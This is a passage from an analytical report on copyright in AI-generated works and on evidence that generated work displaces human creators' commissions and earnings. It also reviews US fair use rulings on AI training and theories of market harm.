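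The brainrot claimants lost partly because their evidence was poor. It included an unsigned list of characters and an unproven account of the creative process. Coraggio (2026) concludes in *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l'AI* that people who create something with AI must also be able to prove that they are its authors. A buyer who plans to rely on copyright should therefore keep dated drafts from the start.

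### Different rules abroad

British law is unusual in protecting some works that have no human author. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the "arrangements necessary" for its creation. Protection lasts for 50 years after the work is made. A publisher could argue that it made the arrangements by choosing the generator and writing the prompts, but a model company might argue that it made them by building the generator.

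A further difficulty with the rule is that copyright in a picture or text requires originality. Courts usually look for originality in an author's own creative choices, and a work without a human author has none. The UK's Intellectual Property Office reviewed the rule in 2022, found no case that had applied it to AI, and left it in place. The government has since proposed repealing it.

Repeal would remove the publisher's best argument for owning a picture made only with prompts, but it would matter less for music. The UK has a separate copyright in sound recordings, which does not depend on human creativity. The producer of a generated track could probably still stop people from copying the recording, but not from performing the tune themselves.

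Chinese courts have ruled both for and against copyright in generated images. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture of a woman that the claimant had made with the generator Stable Diffusion. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's report, the court took his choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments as evidence of personal expression. He won only 500 yuan, about $70. A court in Zhangjiagang later refused to protect pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the designer could not show how her own choices had shaped them. As in Genoa, the quality of the records may matter as much as the number of prompts.

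Japan's official guidance lists the number of attempts as one factor, along with the detail of the prompts, the user's selection from the results and any later changes. South Korea's guidance is closer to the American position and limits protection to the parts a person has changed or creatively arranged. Most EU governments agreed in 2024 that a generated work needs significant human input to qualify. A company that sells the same character in several countries may therefore own a copyright in China but not in the United States.

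### What the provider can promise

Many AI companies state in their terms of service that the user owns the output, but those terms bind only the user and the company. If a picture has no copyright, the company has none to transfer, and a stranger who copies the picture from a website has not agreed to the terms. If two bakeries received almost identical mascots, each would "own" its version under the same terms.

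An AI provider's terms may also reserve commercial use for paying subscribers or let the company reuse what a customer uploads. A publisher should therefore check the terms before uploading an illustrator's sketch, because the illustrator may not have given it permission to license the sketch to an AI company. Vessia (2026) compared providers' terms under American, European and Italian law and found that their American assumptions conflict with European rules, especially on moral rights and the opt-out from training.

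Some providers indemnify buyers against infringement claims by third parties. These indemnities usually cover legal defence and any damages or settlement, but they give the buyer no rights against a rival who copies the output.

Indemnities often apply only to paid business plans. They commonly exclude customers who uploaded material they had no right to use, asked for a copy of an existing work or switched off the provider's filters. Many also exclude claims that arise from changing the output, and trademark claims that arise from using it in business. A buyer who wants a brand character has to edit the picture to gain copyright and use it as a brand to gain trademark rights, but either step may trigger one of these last two exclusions.

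### A generated mascot

Suppose a bakery chain in Chicago uses only prompts to generate a picture of a badger in an apron for its cake boxes. Under the Copyright Office's approach, the chain has no copyright in the badger. It then hires a freelance designer, who repaints the face, makes the ears lopsided and adds a scarf. Copyright covers her changes if they are original enough.

The bakery needs a signed assignment to own that copyright, because a mascot drawing is not normally one of the categories of freelance work that can be a work made for hire. Without an assignment, the only copyright in the mascot belongs to the designer.

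A trademark protects a sign that customers use to identify who supplies a product. It does not require a human author, and it can last as long as the bakery keeps using and renewing it. But it mainly prevents confusion, so the bakery cannot use it to control every copy. The table covers the case where the designer has assigned her copyright and customers already associate the badger with the bakery.

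| What a rival does | What copyright can stop | What trademark can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the unedited badger on its cake boxes | Nothing | The boxes, if customers are likely to be confused |
| Puts the edited badger on its cake boxes | Copying of the designer's changes | The boxes, if customers are likely to be confused |
| Puts the edited badger in a video game | Copying of the designer's changes | The game, if players are likely to think the bakery approved it |
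| Removes the designer's changes and uses the rest in a game | Nothing | The game, if players are likely to think the bakery approved it |
| Draws its own badger baker | Nothing, unless it copies the designer's changes | Only a badger similar enough to cause confusion |

The bakery would have had a stronger copyright if the designer had drawn the badger first and used a generator only to add colour and lighting. As with *Rose Enigma*, copyright would then cover the outline, face and pose she drew, wherever they remained visible.

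Trademark works best for a mascot that a company uses on its own products from the start. Tung Tung Sahur became famous as a meme first, and Law360's *AI 'Brainrot' Fight Tests Copyright, TM Reach Of Viral Memes* discusses whether such a character can later become a trademark. Trademark owners also have to control the quality of licensed products. One critic told GamesBeat that Mementum had simply accepted uses already under way. McKenna considers it a misuse of trademark law to use it to avoid hard questions about copyright. If courts agree, trademark will be less useful for characters that are themselves the product, such as the hero of a cartoon.

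### Whether weak copyright deters buyers

Buyers have the most to lose when they plan to license a work to others. A toy company pays for a character because the owner can stop other companies from selling the same toy. If anyone can copy the character, the toy company has less reason to pay, though it may still pay to avoid a dispute. Dataconomy's *Steal a Brainrot removes Tung Tung Tung Sahur character over copyright* (2025) quotes a TikTok statement that small and big studios had bought licences for Noxa's character. The character still had some licensing value despite weak copyright, but the statement gives no prices and came from someone with an interest in selling more licences.

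The bakery's choice shows how the incentive works. Suppose it can pay $20 for a generated badger, $1,020 for a designer's sketch finished by a generator, or $5,000 for a full commission. Suppose also that there is a one in five chance that somebody will copy the badger in a way that trademark does not stop, costing the bakery $60,000 in lost merchandise licences. Copyright in a commissioned badger would prevent the whole loss, and copyright in the sketch would prevent three-quarters of it.

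The bakery has the same three options for a picture in a two-week advertisement, where copying would cost it only $500. All these figures are invented and leave out legal costs.

| Option | Price | Price plus expected loss, mascot | Price plus expected loss, advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | $20 | $12,020 | $120 |
| Sketch finished by a generator | $1,020 | $4,020 | $1,045 |
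| Full commission | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

For the mascot, the bakery has a good reason to hire a designer, but only for the sketch, so the designer earns $1,000 instead of $5,000. A full commission would become the cheapest option if copyright in the sketch prevented less than about two-thirds of the loss. For the advertisement, generating the picture is by far the cheapest choice. The campaign would be over before a court could do much about a copy, and trademark law would still protect the bakery's name and logo.

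Songs are more like the mascot because their owners earn money from repeated use. A record label that generated both the words and the tune might be unable to stop another singer from releasing the same song. If a person wrote the words and the model composed the tune, the label could protect the words, but a rival could set new words to the same tune.

Some buyers of television music also share in the royalties. In the earlier BBC1 example, generating ten minutes of music saved the production company £1,150. If the company would have taken half of the composer's royalty as music publisher, it would have earned about £346 from each evening broadcast. Assuming that PRS paid nothing for the generated music, the company's lost royalties would exceed the saving at the fourth evening broadcast, even after PRS's 13% charge. A producer who expects many repeats therefore has a reason to keep commissioning,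 but only if it takes a share of the royalty.

Much generated work also becomes part of something a person created. The Copyright Office says that a film with generated special effects can have copyright as a whole, even if the effects on their own cannot. Similarly, a publisher that generates a book cover still owns or licenses the rights in the novel. A rival could reuse the picture, but the publisher would rarely lose many sales as a result. The human authorship requirement therefore does little to protect the illustrator in the earlier book-cover example.

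Other companies may not know which parts of a work are generated, which further weakens their incentive to copy it. A company that sees a badger on a bakery's cake box cannot easily tell whether an illustrator drew it, and may leave it alone to be safe. The bakery then gets some of the benefit of copyright without owning one. This lasts only until a dispute reaches court, where the bakery may have to hand over its prompts.

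Low production costs also reduce the harm that copying does to a work's producer. Xiyin Tang and colleagues told the Copyright Office that copyright lets creators recover what they spend on a work before others can copy it cheaply. When a work costs almost nothing to make, its producer can compete with imitators without that protection. Their argument fits an advertising picture that the buyer replaces every two weeks, but it fits a character less well, because most of a character's value comes from the money and time its owner later spends making it popular.

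No direct evidence shows how often buyers commission a person in order to secure copyright. The AI company Hugging Face told the Office that the hope of owning outputs drives little or no innovation in generative AI, and other commenters noted that the technology had grown fast without copyright protection for outputs. These observations concern the companies that build models. They suggest that weak copyright has not held back the supply of generators, but they provide little evidence of whether a toy company still hires an illustrator.

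Some commenters on the Office's inquiry wanted more protection for generated work, to encourage people to make more of it. The Office found no case for this, and had heard concerns that a growing supply of generated work would weaken people's incentives to create. Stronger protection would also remove one of the few commercial reasons to pay a designer for the bakery's sketch. The British repeal proposal would add one, since a London company could no longer own its mascot on the basis that it had arranged for a computer to make it.

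## Whether generated work is replacing commissions

Since the first popular generators came out in 2022, economists have looked for displacement, in which human creators lose sales or commissions to generated work. They have found it most clearly on websites that sell pictures or match freelancers with clients. US statistics on artists' earnings showed little sign of it up to 2024.

Many of these studies use a "difference-in-differences" design. Researchers compare changes in a group of creators whom a new generator should affect with changes in a similar group whom it should affect much less. If illustrators' sales fell by 12% while sculptors' sales fell by 2%, researchers would attribute a fall of about 10% to the generator. The comparison removes the effects of anything that hits both groups, such as a recession. It also removes any harm the generator does to both, so it can understate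 the total harm.

### Picture marketplaces

Goldberg and Lam (*Generative AI in Equilibrium*, 2025) studied one of the largest stock-image websites, where subscribers download ready-made pictures. In December 2022 the site announced that artists could sell generated pictures if they labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The site still banned generated pictures of real brands, so the researchers used searches for brands such as Starbucks as a comparison group. They divided their sample of about 3.3 million pictures by 62,124 artists into 1,841 small markets by search term.

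*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives newer estimates for what appears to be the same website. In both sets of estimates, the market grew while human artists sold less.

| Change relative to brand searches | Goldberg and Lam | Goldberg |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures, all | +119% | +136% |
| New pictures made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists, all | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −22% | −29% |
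| Sales, all | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of pictures made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 paper's introduction presents a logarithmic coefficient of 0.390 as a 39% rise in total sales. The correct conversion is a 48% rise (e^0.390 ≈ 1.48), and the table converts the paper's other coefficients the same way.

We can use these estimates to calculate roughly how many generated pictures replaced human ones. Suppose a market used to sell 100 human-made pictures a month. On the 2025 figures, it would now sell 148, of which 68 are human-made and 80 generated. Human artists would have lost 32 sales, so about two-fifths of the generated sales would have replaced theirs, and the other 48 would be additional. On the 2026 figures, the share replaced is about a quarter (28 of 110). Both results are approximate because the estimates are averages over many small markets.

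Some of the decline came before the site sold any generated pictures. In the six months after the announcement, uploads of human-made pictures fell by about 14% and their sales by about 13%. Some artists may have left early, expecting to lose out. Some buyers may have started generating their own pictures, which would reduce demand for ordinary pictures more than for pictures of real brands.

Uploads made without AI fell by about 17% in markets where the pictures mainly showed people, compared with about 23% in other markets. The site requires a signed release for any recognisable person, which is simple for a photographer who has hired a model but awkward for someone who has generated a face. Rules about labels and permissions may therefore preserve some human work even when the technology could replace it.

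Stock pictures are a much cheaper alternative to commissions. If a subscriber pays $30 a month for ten pictures, the artist receives about $1 a month for each. The study also cannot measure price cuts, because the site charges the same for every picture. The study is good evidence that buyers will accept a generated picture in place of one made by a person, but it does not measure how many publishers stopped commissioning covers.

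In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a Japanese website where artists post anime and manga pictures. NovelAI, an image generator specialising in that style, launched in October 2022. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of comics. A comic character needs to look the same in every panel, which the generators of the time did badly. The researchers therefore compared 674,668 illustrators with 59,887 comic artists who had posted before the launch.

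By March 2023, illustrators' uploads had fallen by 10.1% relative to comic artists'. They fell by 14.3% among illustrators who mostly linked their posts to places where they sold work, and by 9.4% among the rest. The most prolific 1% posted about 15% less, while the least productive half posted about 7% more, possibly because AI helped some of them with sketches.

Uploads are a poor measure of income, since an illustrator might post less because she has more paid work. Bookmarks, which users add to pictures they want to keep, make that explanation less likely, because an illustration received roughly 30% fewer new bookmarks a month relative to a comic. Artists on Pixiv earn money from attention through subscriptions and paid requests, so fewer bookmarks probably mean fewer requests later. Bookmarks also fell more for fan art of games and series that had attracted more generated pictures.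 Uploads showed the same pattern, but the evidence was statistically weak.

Newcomers posted about 90% of the generated work on Pixiv, and those who relied on AI averaged 15 illustrations a month. Established illustrators averaged fewer than two a month, and under 0.5% of them switched to working mainly with AI. Most of the people who gained from the generator were not the ones who lost audience to it.

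### Commissions on freelance platforms

The closest measurement of commissions themselves comes from China. Hackers stole NovelAI's model in October 2022 and released it for anyone to run for free. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, used the leak to study a Chinese platform where customers describe a picture, set a budget and hire an artist. They analysed 197,068 records from January 2022 to February 2023, comparing orders for anime characters, which the model could draw, with orders for wallpaper, which it could not.

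They report that the average price of the anime orders fell by 64%, the number of orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose by 56%. These cannot all be ordinary percentages, because 121% more orders at a 64% lower price would reduce revenue by a fifth. The figures are almost exactly consistent if they are logarithmic coefficients like those in the stock-image study, which would mean that the average price fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%.

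Most of the growth came from cheap personal orders. Prices, volumes and revenue for commercial orders, which carry a different licence, stayed fairly stable. Some of the fall in the average price therefore reflects a larger share of small jobs, and a publisher did not necessarily pay half as much for the same picture. Artists who had joined before the leak received 97% of the later orders, whereas on Pixiv newcomers supplied most of the generated work.

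That is the most encouraging result for illustrators, but it covers less than five months after the leak, when the model could draw only one style. Revenue also doesn't measure hours worked. An artist who fills three times as many orders for 75% more money earns less per picture, and earns more per hour only if each picture takes much less time.

Early studies of general freelance platforms found fewer jobs. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) summarises results from Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025). Within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, job posts for writing and coding that AI could easily automate fell by 21% relative to more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that freelancers in the most affected occupations lost both jobs and earnings. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025),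 which reviews this research, reports that a strong reputation did not protect them.

The same review cites a study by Teutloff and colleagues in which short jobs declined most. According to *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), that study found that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%. Estimates vary this widely partly because the studies count different things. A job post for a $20 slogan counts as much as one for a $2,000 brochure, so posts can fall faster than freelancers' earnings.

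*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) has the most recent data, covering 2.26 million contracts for 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Each type of work has an exposure score, which is the share of its tasks that a language model could speed up by at least half. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in translation, the most exposed type of work, fell by about 7.0% relative to work with a score of zero. Over the last four quarters of the data, the fall was 9.6%.

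Writers have about three-quarters of translators' exposure. On the paper's linear scale, that implies a fall of about 5% overall and 7% in the most recent year.

Siddiq and Zhang mainly studied how clients choose among freelancers. For each quarter, they predicted a freelancer's number of contracts from four kinds of information: her self-description, her education and experience, her reputation on the platform, and her hourly rate. They then used Shapley values, the formula described earlier for dividing a royalty pool, to divide each prediction among the four. In the most exposed work, the part due to self-description, experience and reputation fell by 7.8%, and the part due to price rose by 1.1%. Together these changes account for the 7% fall in contracts.

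A simpler test gives similar results. Freelancers with strong profiles win more contracts than those with weak ones, but after ChatGPT that advantage shrank by an extra 6.2% in the most exposed work, and by 10.3% in the last year. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers. When the exposure scores were shuffled at random among types of work, shifts as large as those in the last year appeared in 17% of the shuffles for profiles and 12% for price, so the evidence that clients now care less about quality is only suggestive.

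Upwork's hourly rates come from a single snapshot in March 2026, so the study cannot measure how far rates fell. It is also much more informative about text than about pictures or music. Its scores measure exposure to language models and are zero for graphic design and music production, 0.02 for photography and 0.05 for illustration. Designers and musicians are therefore part of the comparison group. If image and music generators have also reduced their work, the fall for writers and translators is larger than the estimate, which also leaves out designers' and musicians' own losses.

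Hasan's interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025 help explain how prices fall. Of the 30, 21 used generative AI in their own work and 16 said it was replacing freelance work. A former designer said his community had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people now charged $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced competitors first, then design templates and AI. Another freelancer said clients offered less because "I can do this with AI, too."

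The possibility of generating the work was enough to lower the client's offer in that negotiation, and a count of generated works would miss that loss. However, only three of the 30 interviewees described price pressure directly, and Hasan presents the interviews as evidence of how it happens, not how often.

### What buyers save

Stevens measured the saving from the buyer's side. He works for Ramp, a company that manages business spending, and used its records of payments by thousands of US firms from 2021 to 2025. All the firms had bought work through platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. These platforms' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

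Firms that had relied most on freelance platforms spent three cents more on AI for each dollar less they spent on freelancers. The next most reliant group spent 30 cents more. At the first rate, replacing the £650 book cover in the earlier example would add £19.50 in AI spending, almost the same as the £20 subscription assumed there. At the second rate, it would add £195.

The true saving is probably smaller than the three-cent figure suggests. That figure leaves out spending on specialist image generators and the time staff spend writing prompts and correcting results. A firm that stopped using Upwork may also have hired the same designer directly. More than half of the firms spent nothing on the platforms three years later, but some would have stopped anyway, because few businesses need a freelancer every year. The figures cover all freelance work, including programming. Ramp also sells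 its services to firms that want to cut costs.

Buyers on the stock-image website gained more choice. Goldberg estimates that the quality of pictures, measured by their visual features, rose by 10% overall. But the generated pictures clustered heavily around similar features, which limits the value of adding more.

Some of the benefit goes to people who would never have paid the old price, like the self-published novelist in the earlier example. The extra personal orders in China suggest that there are many such people, although the customers there still hired artists. An illustrator may still lose a potential client if one of these people generates a picture now but could have afforded her later.

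### National statistics

Much creative work happens outside the platforms where displacement is easy to measure. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) uses US employment and earnings data from 2017 to 2024, including a Census Bureau survey that covers self-employed artists. It compares artistic occupations according to how much language models could affect them. Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall noticeably, and rose slightly in some tests. The evidence on jobs was mixed, with weaker growth in 2023 for some exposed occupations.

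Makridis's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* gives exposure scores of about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers. Siddiq and Zhang, using a narrower version of the index, give animators only 0.05. This large disagreement about which artists AI should affect makes a finding of "no difference between exposed and unexposed artists" hard to interpret. The index also measures exposure to language models, although video generators are a greater threat to animators.

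From 2022 to 2024, hours rose more clearly than earnings for artists in occupations exposed to AI. Their earnings rose modestly in 2023 and then lost some of that gain. Explaining his results in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (Association for Cultural Economics International), Makridis suggests that AI may lead to more drafts and coordination without higher pay. An artist who works 10% more hours for the same annual income earns about 9% less per hour, but annual earnings figures don't show that loss.

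Makridis expects harm to appear in contracts and bargaining before it appears in wages. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), he says he is optimistic but notes that the research covers only the early days of generative AI. An illustrator who leaves for another job may also drop out of the figures for artists, and average earnings can then stay steady because the people who lost most are no longer counted.

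Employment data for the creative industries look worse than the data on artists' earnings. *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026) found that US employment in publishing, film, recorded music and broadcasting declined after late 2022, while average employment in other industries grew. The paper does not attribute the decline to AI. The 2023 writers' strike stopped much film and television work during that period, and the payroll figures for publishing include software companies. The data also exclude freelancers, who do most of the commissioned work discussed here.

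### What creators report

Researchers can use surveys to reach creators who don't use platforms and to ask them why they lost a job. The main weakness of surveys is self-selection, meaning that people choose whether to answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 illustrators have lost work to AI. If 30% of those 100 answer a survey but only 10% of the other 900 do, 30 of the 120 respondents will have lost work. The survey result would be 25%, although the true figure is 10%.

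A larger survey can have the same problem. In a Japanese survey reported by The Decoder, about one in ten of the 24,991 respondents said they had lost income to generative AI. Chance has almost no effect on a result from a sample this large, but the share among all Japanese creatives could still be higher or lower. Creators who feel threatened have a reason to respond, while those who have already left the profession may never see the questionnaire. Even so, about 2,500 people reported a loss, which is enough to show that the losses extend beyond a few illustrators.

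Self-selection may also affect Jiang and colleagues' survey of visual artists. Its finding that 57% reported weaker bargaining power is not directly comparable with the Japanese figure, because an artist can lose bargaining power before losing any income.

The UK's Association of Photographers has published figures for the income that photographers lost to generative AI. Dividing the total loss by the average loss gives only about 29 people, so the average probably describes the few photographers who reported a loss and could put a number on it. Multiplying it by the number of professional photographers in the UK would therefore greatly exaggerate the total loss. The average may still be accurate for those 29, and losing one advertising job can cost a photographer several thousand pounds.

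Adobe also surveys creators, but it sells the Firefly generator and benefits from evidence that creators like such tools. Its customers are more likely than other artists to have found a use for AI, so surveying them can show how creators use it but not what happened to those whose clients stopped hiring them. Trade bodies have the opposite interest because they are campaigning for payment and stronger rights.

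### How the results fit together

Artists' earnings can fall on online platforms while staying stable nationally, because routine online commissions are a small part of what artists do. Official statistics often put illustrators in the same occupation as painters and sculptors. In a hypothetical occupation of 1,000 people, 200 live on routine online commissions and earn £10,000 a year each, while the other 800 earn £30,000 each. If AI cuts the first group's income by 30%, the occupation's total earnings fall from £26 million to £25.4 million, or by 2.3%. A fall that small could easily go unnoticed in national data.

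The number of commissions can also rise while creators earn less. If an illustrator goes from drawing 10 covers a year at £650 each to 13 at £450, her commissions rise by 30% but her income falls by 10%, from £6,500 to £5,850.

The comparison groups also limit what these studies can detect. The Pixiv study compares illustrators with comic artists, the Upwork study compares translators and writers with designers and others, and Makridis compares artists with other artists. None of them compares creators with how they would have fared without generative AI. If a generator reduced everybody's fees by the same percentage, all three comparisons would show no effect.

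Most of the data are also old by the standards of this technology. The Pixiv and Chinese studies end in early 2023, and Makridis's earnings data end in 2024. Only the Upwork data reach 2026, and they show the effect still growing. The early results therefore probably understate the current loss in types of work that generators did poorly at the time. But extending the early trends in a straight line would be a mistake, because clients who have already stopped commissioning cannot add to later losses.

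The studies suggest that generated work has affected human creators but has not yet replaced most of them. Buyers have switched to generated work for some kinds of commissions and put pressure on prices for others. The total loss of commissions is unknown because no study follows a representative group of buyers and records what they would have commissioned without generative AI.

### Which commissions are most exposed

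The evidence suggests that generated work is replacing commissions for short, stand-alone jobs in which the client can tell at a glance whether the result is good enough. The ranking below is an inference from the studies and from the buyers' incentives described earlier.

| Commission | Exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple logo, banner or short web article | High | The buyer needs one usable result and has little to lose from a weak one |
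| Routine translation | High | Language models can do most of the task |
| General decorative picture | High | Buyers already accept generated stock pictures |
| Book cover | Medium to high | It is a single image, but the publisher may want a specific idea and several changes |
| Character for toys or games | Medium | The buyer wants copyright, but may pay only for a sketch |
| Comic or picture book | Medium, and rising | Characters have to stay the same from page to page |
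| Photograph of a real person or event | Low | A generator cannot record what happened |
| Live performance | Low | The audience is paying for the performer's presence |

The comic artists' advantage came from a weakness in the generators of 2022, so it may not last. A news photographer's advantage is more secure because readers want a picture of the actual event. But the same photographer might lose a commission to illustrate a feature about stress at work, where any picture of a tired office worker would do.

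The largest gap in the evidence is on television music. Makridis gives composers a high exposure score and Siddiq and Zhang give music production a score of zero, but neither study counts commissions for background music. The ten minutes of documentary music in the earlier example are cheap, functional and mostly anonymous, which suggests high exposure. But a production company that shares in the composer's royalty has some reason to keep hiring composers. There is no good measurement of which matters more, though music industry organisations have published forecasts of lost income.

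Routine jobs also help beginners build a reputation. Of the 30 freelancers Hasan interviewed, 25 were students, and several said that AI hurt newcomers most. One web developer said that his field no longer had junior positions. An established illustrator may keep her clients while the small jobs that beginners learn from disappear, and that loss would take years to show up in statistics on current earnings.

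## Whether lost commissions count as copyright harm

Studies of displacement count jobs that creators did not get, but a copyright claim requires an existing work. If a publisher generates a cover instead of hiring an illustrator, the illustrator can sue for infringement only over pictures she has already made, and only if somebody copied them.

The developer of a generator may have copied an illustrator's pictures for training. In the United States, the developer will then plead fair use, and the court must consider, as the fourth factor, the effect on "the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work". Her lost income matters here as a reason to reject that defence. She has no case if no developer copied her pictures, however many clients she has lost. If her whole portfolio is in a training collection, she may have a good case even while fully booked.

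A copyright owner who wins her case may not recover the fees she lost. If she registered her works in time, she can choose statutory damages, normally $750 to $30,000 for each work. For 40 separately registered covers, the minimum is $30,000, however many commissions she has lost. She could instead claim her actual losses, but she would have to prove that she lost the commissions because the developer copied her pictures. That is hard if a generator trained on the work of a hundred similar illustrators would have produced an equally usable cover without her pictures.

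A lost commission can also be a loss to an existing work, because copyright covers new works derived from an old one. Suppose an illustrator drew a detective for the covers of three novels, and the publisher uses AI to generate the same detective for the fourth. The new cover may be an unlicensed derivative of her drawings, in which case the publisher owes her for using them. It is difficult to determine how much the new cover must take from the old drawings to count as a derivative, and an artist's recent case against the publisher Hachette failed on this question.

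### Three kinds of market harm

Creators have claimed three kinds of harm under the fourth factor. An output can substitute for a particular work, a developer can avoid paying a fee to train on a work, or generated works can dilute the market for human ones.

| Harm | Example | Could an illustrator plead it after losing a cover commission? |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A card company uses a generated near-copy of her fox | Only if the output copies one of her existing pictures |
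| Lost training fee | A developer trains on her portfolio without paying | Yes, but the loss is the training fee and not the commission |
| Market dilution | Publishers license fewer of her old pictures because generated ones are cheaper | Yes, but judges disagree about whether this harm counts |

Dilution comes closest to what has happened to her, but it may cover only part of her loss. Suppose she earns £3,000 a year from licensing old pictures and £6,500 from drawing ten new covers. If generators reduce both by 30%, she loses £900 in licences and £1,950 in commissions. On a narrow reading of the fourth factor, only the £900 counts as harm to "the copyrighted work", which is less than a third of her £2,850 loss.

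The illustrator could argue that the "value" of her earlier covers includes the commissions they bring in, because art directors hire her after seeing them. A generator that can imitate the covers would then reduce their value. This wider reading fits the words of the statute, but it would also make ordinary imitation by another illustrator look like copyright harm. None of the main American rulings on AI training adopts it.

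### Outputs that replace a particular work

Three authors sued Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic* for training its language model, Claude, on their books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The broadcaster Michigan Public (2025) covered the training ruling as a victory for the company. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave anyone copies of their books, so the judge had no output to consider as a substitute for a particular book. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. According to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), the settlement does not release claims over Claude's outputs, so the authors could still bring them.

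Two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case brought by 13 authors. Even with prompts designed to extract the text, Meta's expert could not get its Llama model to reproduce more than about 50 words of any of their books, which is too little to substitute for buying one.

Other books might produce a different result. Copyright Alliance's *ICYMI* describes a study by researchers at Stanford, Cornell and West Virginia University, who found that some publicly downloadable language models can reproduce substantial parts of books they were trained on. Models tend to memorise works that appear many times in the training data. An illustrator whose famous cover has been copied across thousands of websites is therefore more likely to find a near-copy in a model's output than one whose pictures appear only in her own portfolio.

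The appeals court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* took a broader view of substitution. Ross's search tool showed users only passages from public judgments, never Westlaw headnotes. The copying took place earlier, when a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross. Each memo contained a legal question and several passages from judgments, graded by how well they answered it. The contractor's staff based many of the questions on headnotes, and the ruling concerned 2,243 headnotes that they had plainly copied.

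Ross argued that training a machine was a new purpose. The court replied that both companies used the headnotes to help people find law, and called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best" (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). Ross had compared its service with Westlaw in advertisements, and some law firms had switched. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that the market-harm factor favored Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. The court therefore looked at whether the finished product competed with the owner's, even though Ross's product displayed no copies of the headnotes.

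That reasoning could help an illustrator. A developer that trains on book covers and sells a tool for making them also has the same purpose as the illustrators whose work it copied. An image generator doesn't send customers to those illustrators, just as Ross's tool sent nobody to Westlaw. The court distinguished Google's book-scanning project partly on that ground, because a search result could lead a reader to buy the book.

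The court also rejected convenience as an excuse: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Ross could have written its questions from some ten million judgments that were free to use, but using the headnotes was quicker. Some image generators have been trained on licensed pictures, which weakens any claim by developers that unlicensed copying was necessary, even if public-domain pictures alone would make a poor model.

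### A lost training fee

Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as harm. Alsup held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to a market for licensing their books as training data. Chhabria found the argument for counting those fees circular.

The US Copyright Office had taken a different view in its pre-publication report on AI training, released in May 2025. It said a lost fee should count where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. Where the obstacles to licensing cannot be overcome, there is no market to harm, and the fourth factor may favour the developer. This approach would give record labels a stronger claim than illustrators, because the labels already sell licences. An individual illustrator would probably have to show that a picture library or collecting society was licensing work like hers.

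At the *Ross* hearing in June 2026, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had proved the market existed by paying a contractor after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. Ross answered that nobody else had ever used headnotes to train AI, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The judges asked whether the burden of proving market harm should decide the matter at all.

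In September, the court ruled for Thomson Reuters. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes its finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". The court noted that Thomson Reuters already trained its own AI products on the headnotes, and held that the lack of licences to other companies did not disprove the market. Mills's title overstates the result, because the court weighed all four fair use factors and the case involved a rival product. A developer that competes less directly with the owner could still win even if a licensing market exists.

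The finding may still matter to illustrators, because few of them have ever sold a training licence. If the reasoning extends to pictures, the lack of past sales will not defeat their claim. But Thomson Reuters could point to its own AI products as evidence that the headnotes were valuable for training, and most illustrators have no such products.

Even if an illustrator won this point completely, she would recover only the price of a training licence. If a developer would have paid £50 to train on her cover, she would recover £50, however many commissions she later lost to the finished generator.

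### Market dilution

Alsup rejected the dilution argument outright, for much the same reason as Sag. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well will produce a flood of competing books.

Chhabria called the comparison to teaching inapt because a model can help one person produce thousands of novels in an afternoon, which no teacher can do. He wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances because a flood of generated works damages the market for the originals. He expected the damage to vary with the kind of work. Readers may stay loyal to a famous novelist while an unknown romance writer struggles to be noticed, and a model cannot replace reporting on an event that has just happened.

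Meta still won, because the authors had hardly argued dilution and produced no useful evidence of it. The judge said they had "made the wrong arguments" and limited his ruling to those 13 people, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Authors' Copyright Lawsuit Against Meta Over AI Training* (2025). His remarks on dilution did not decide the case, so other judges need not follow them.

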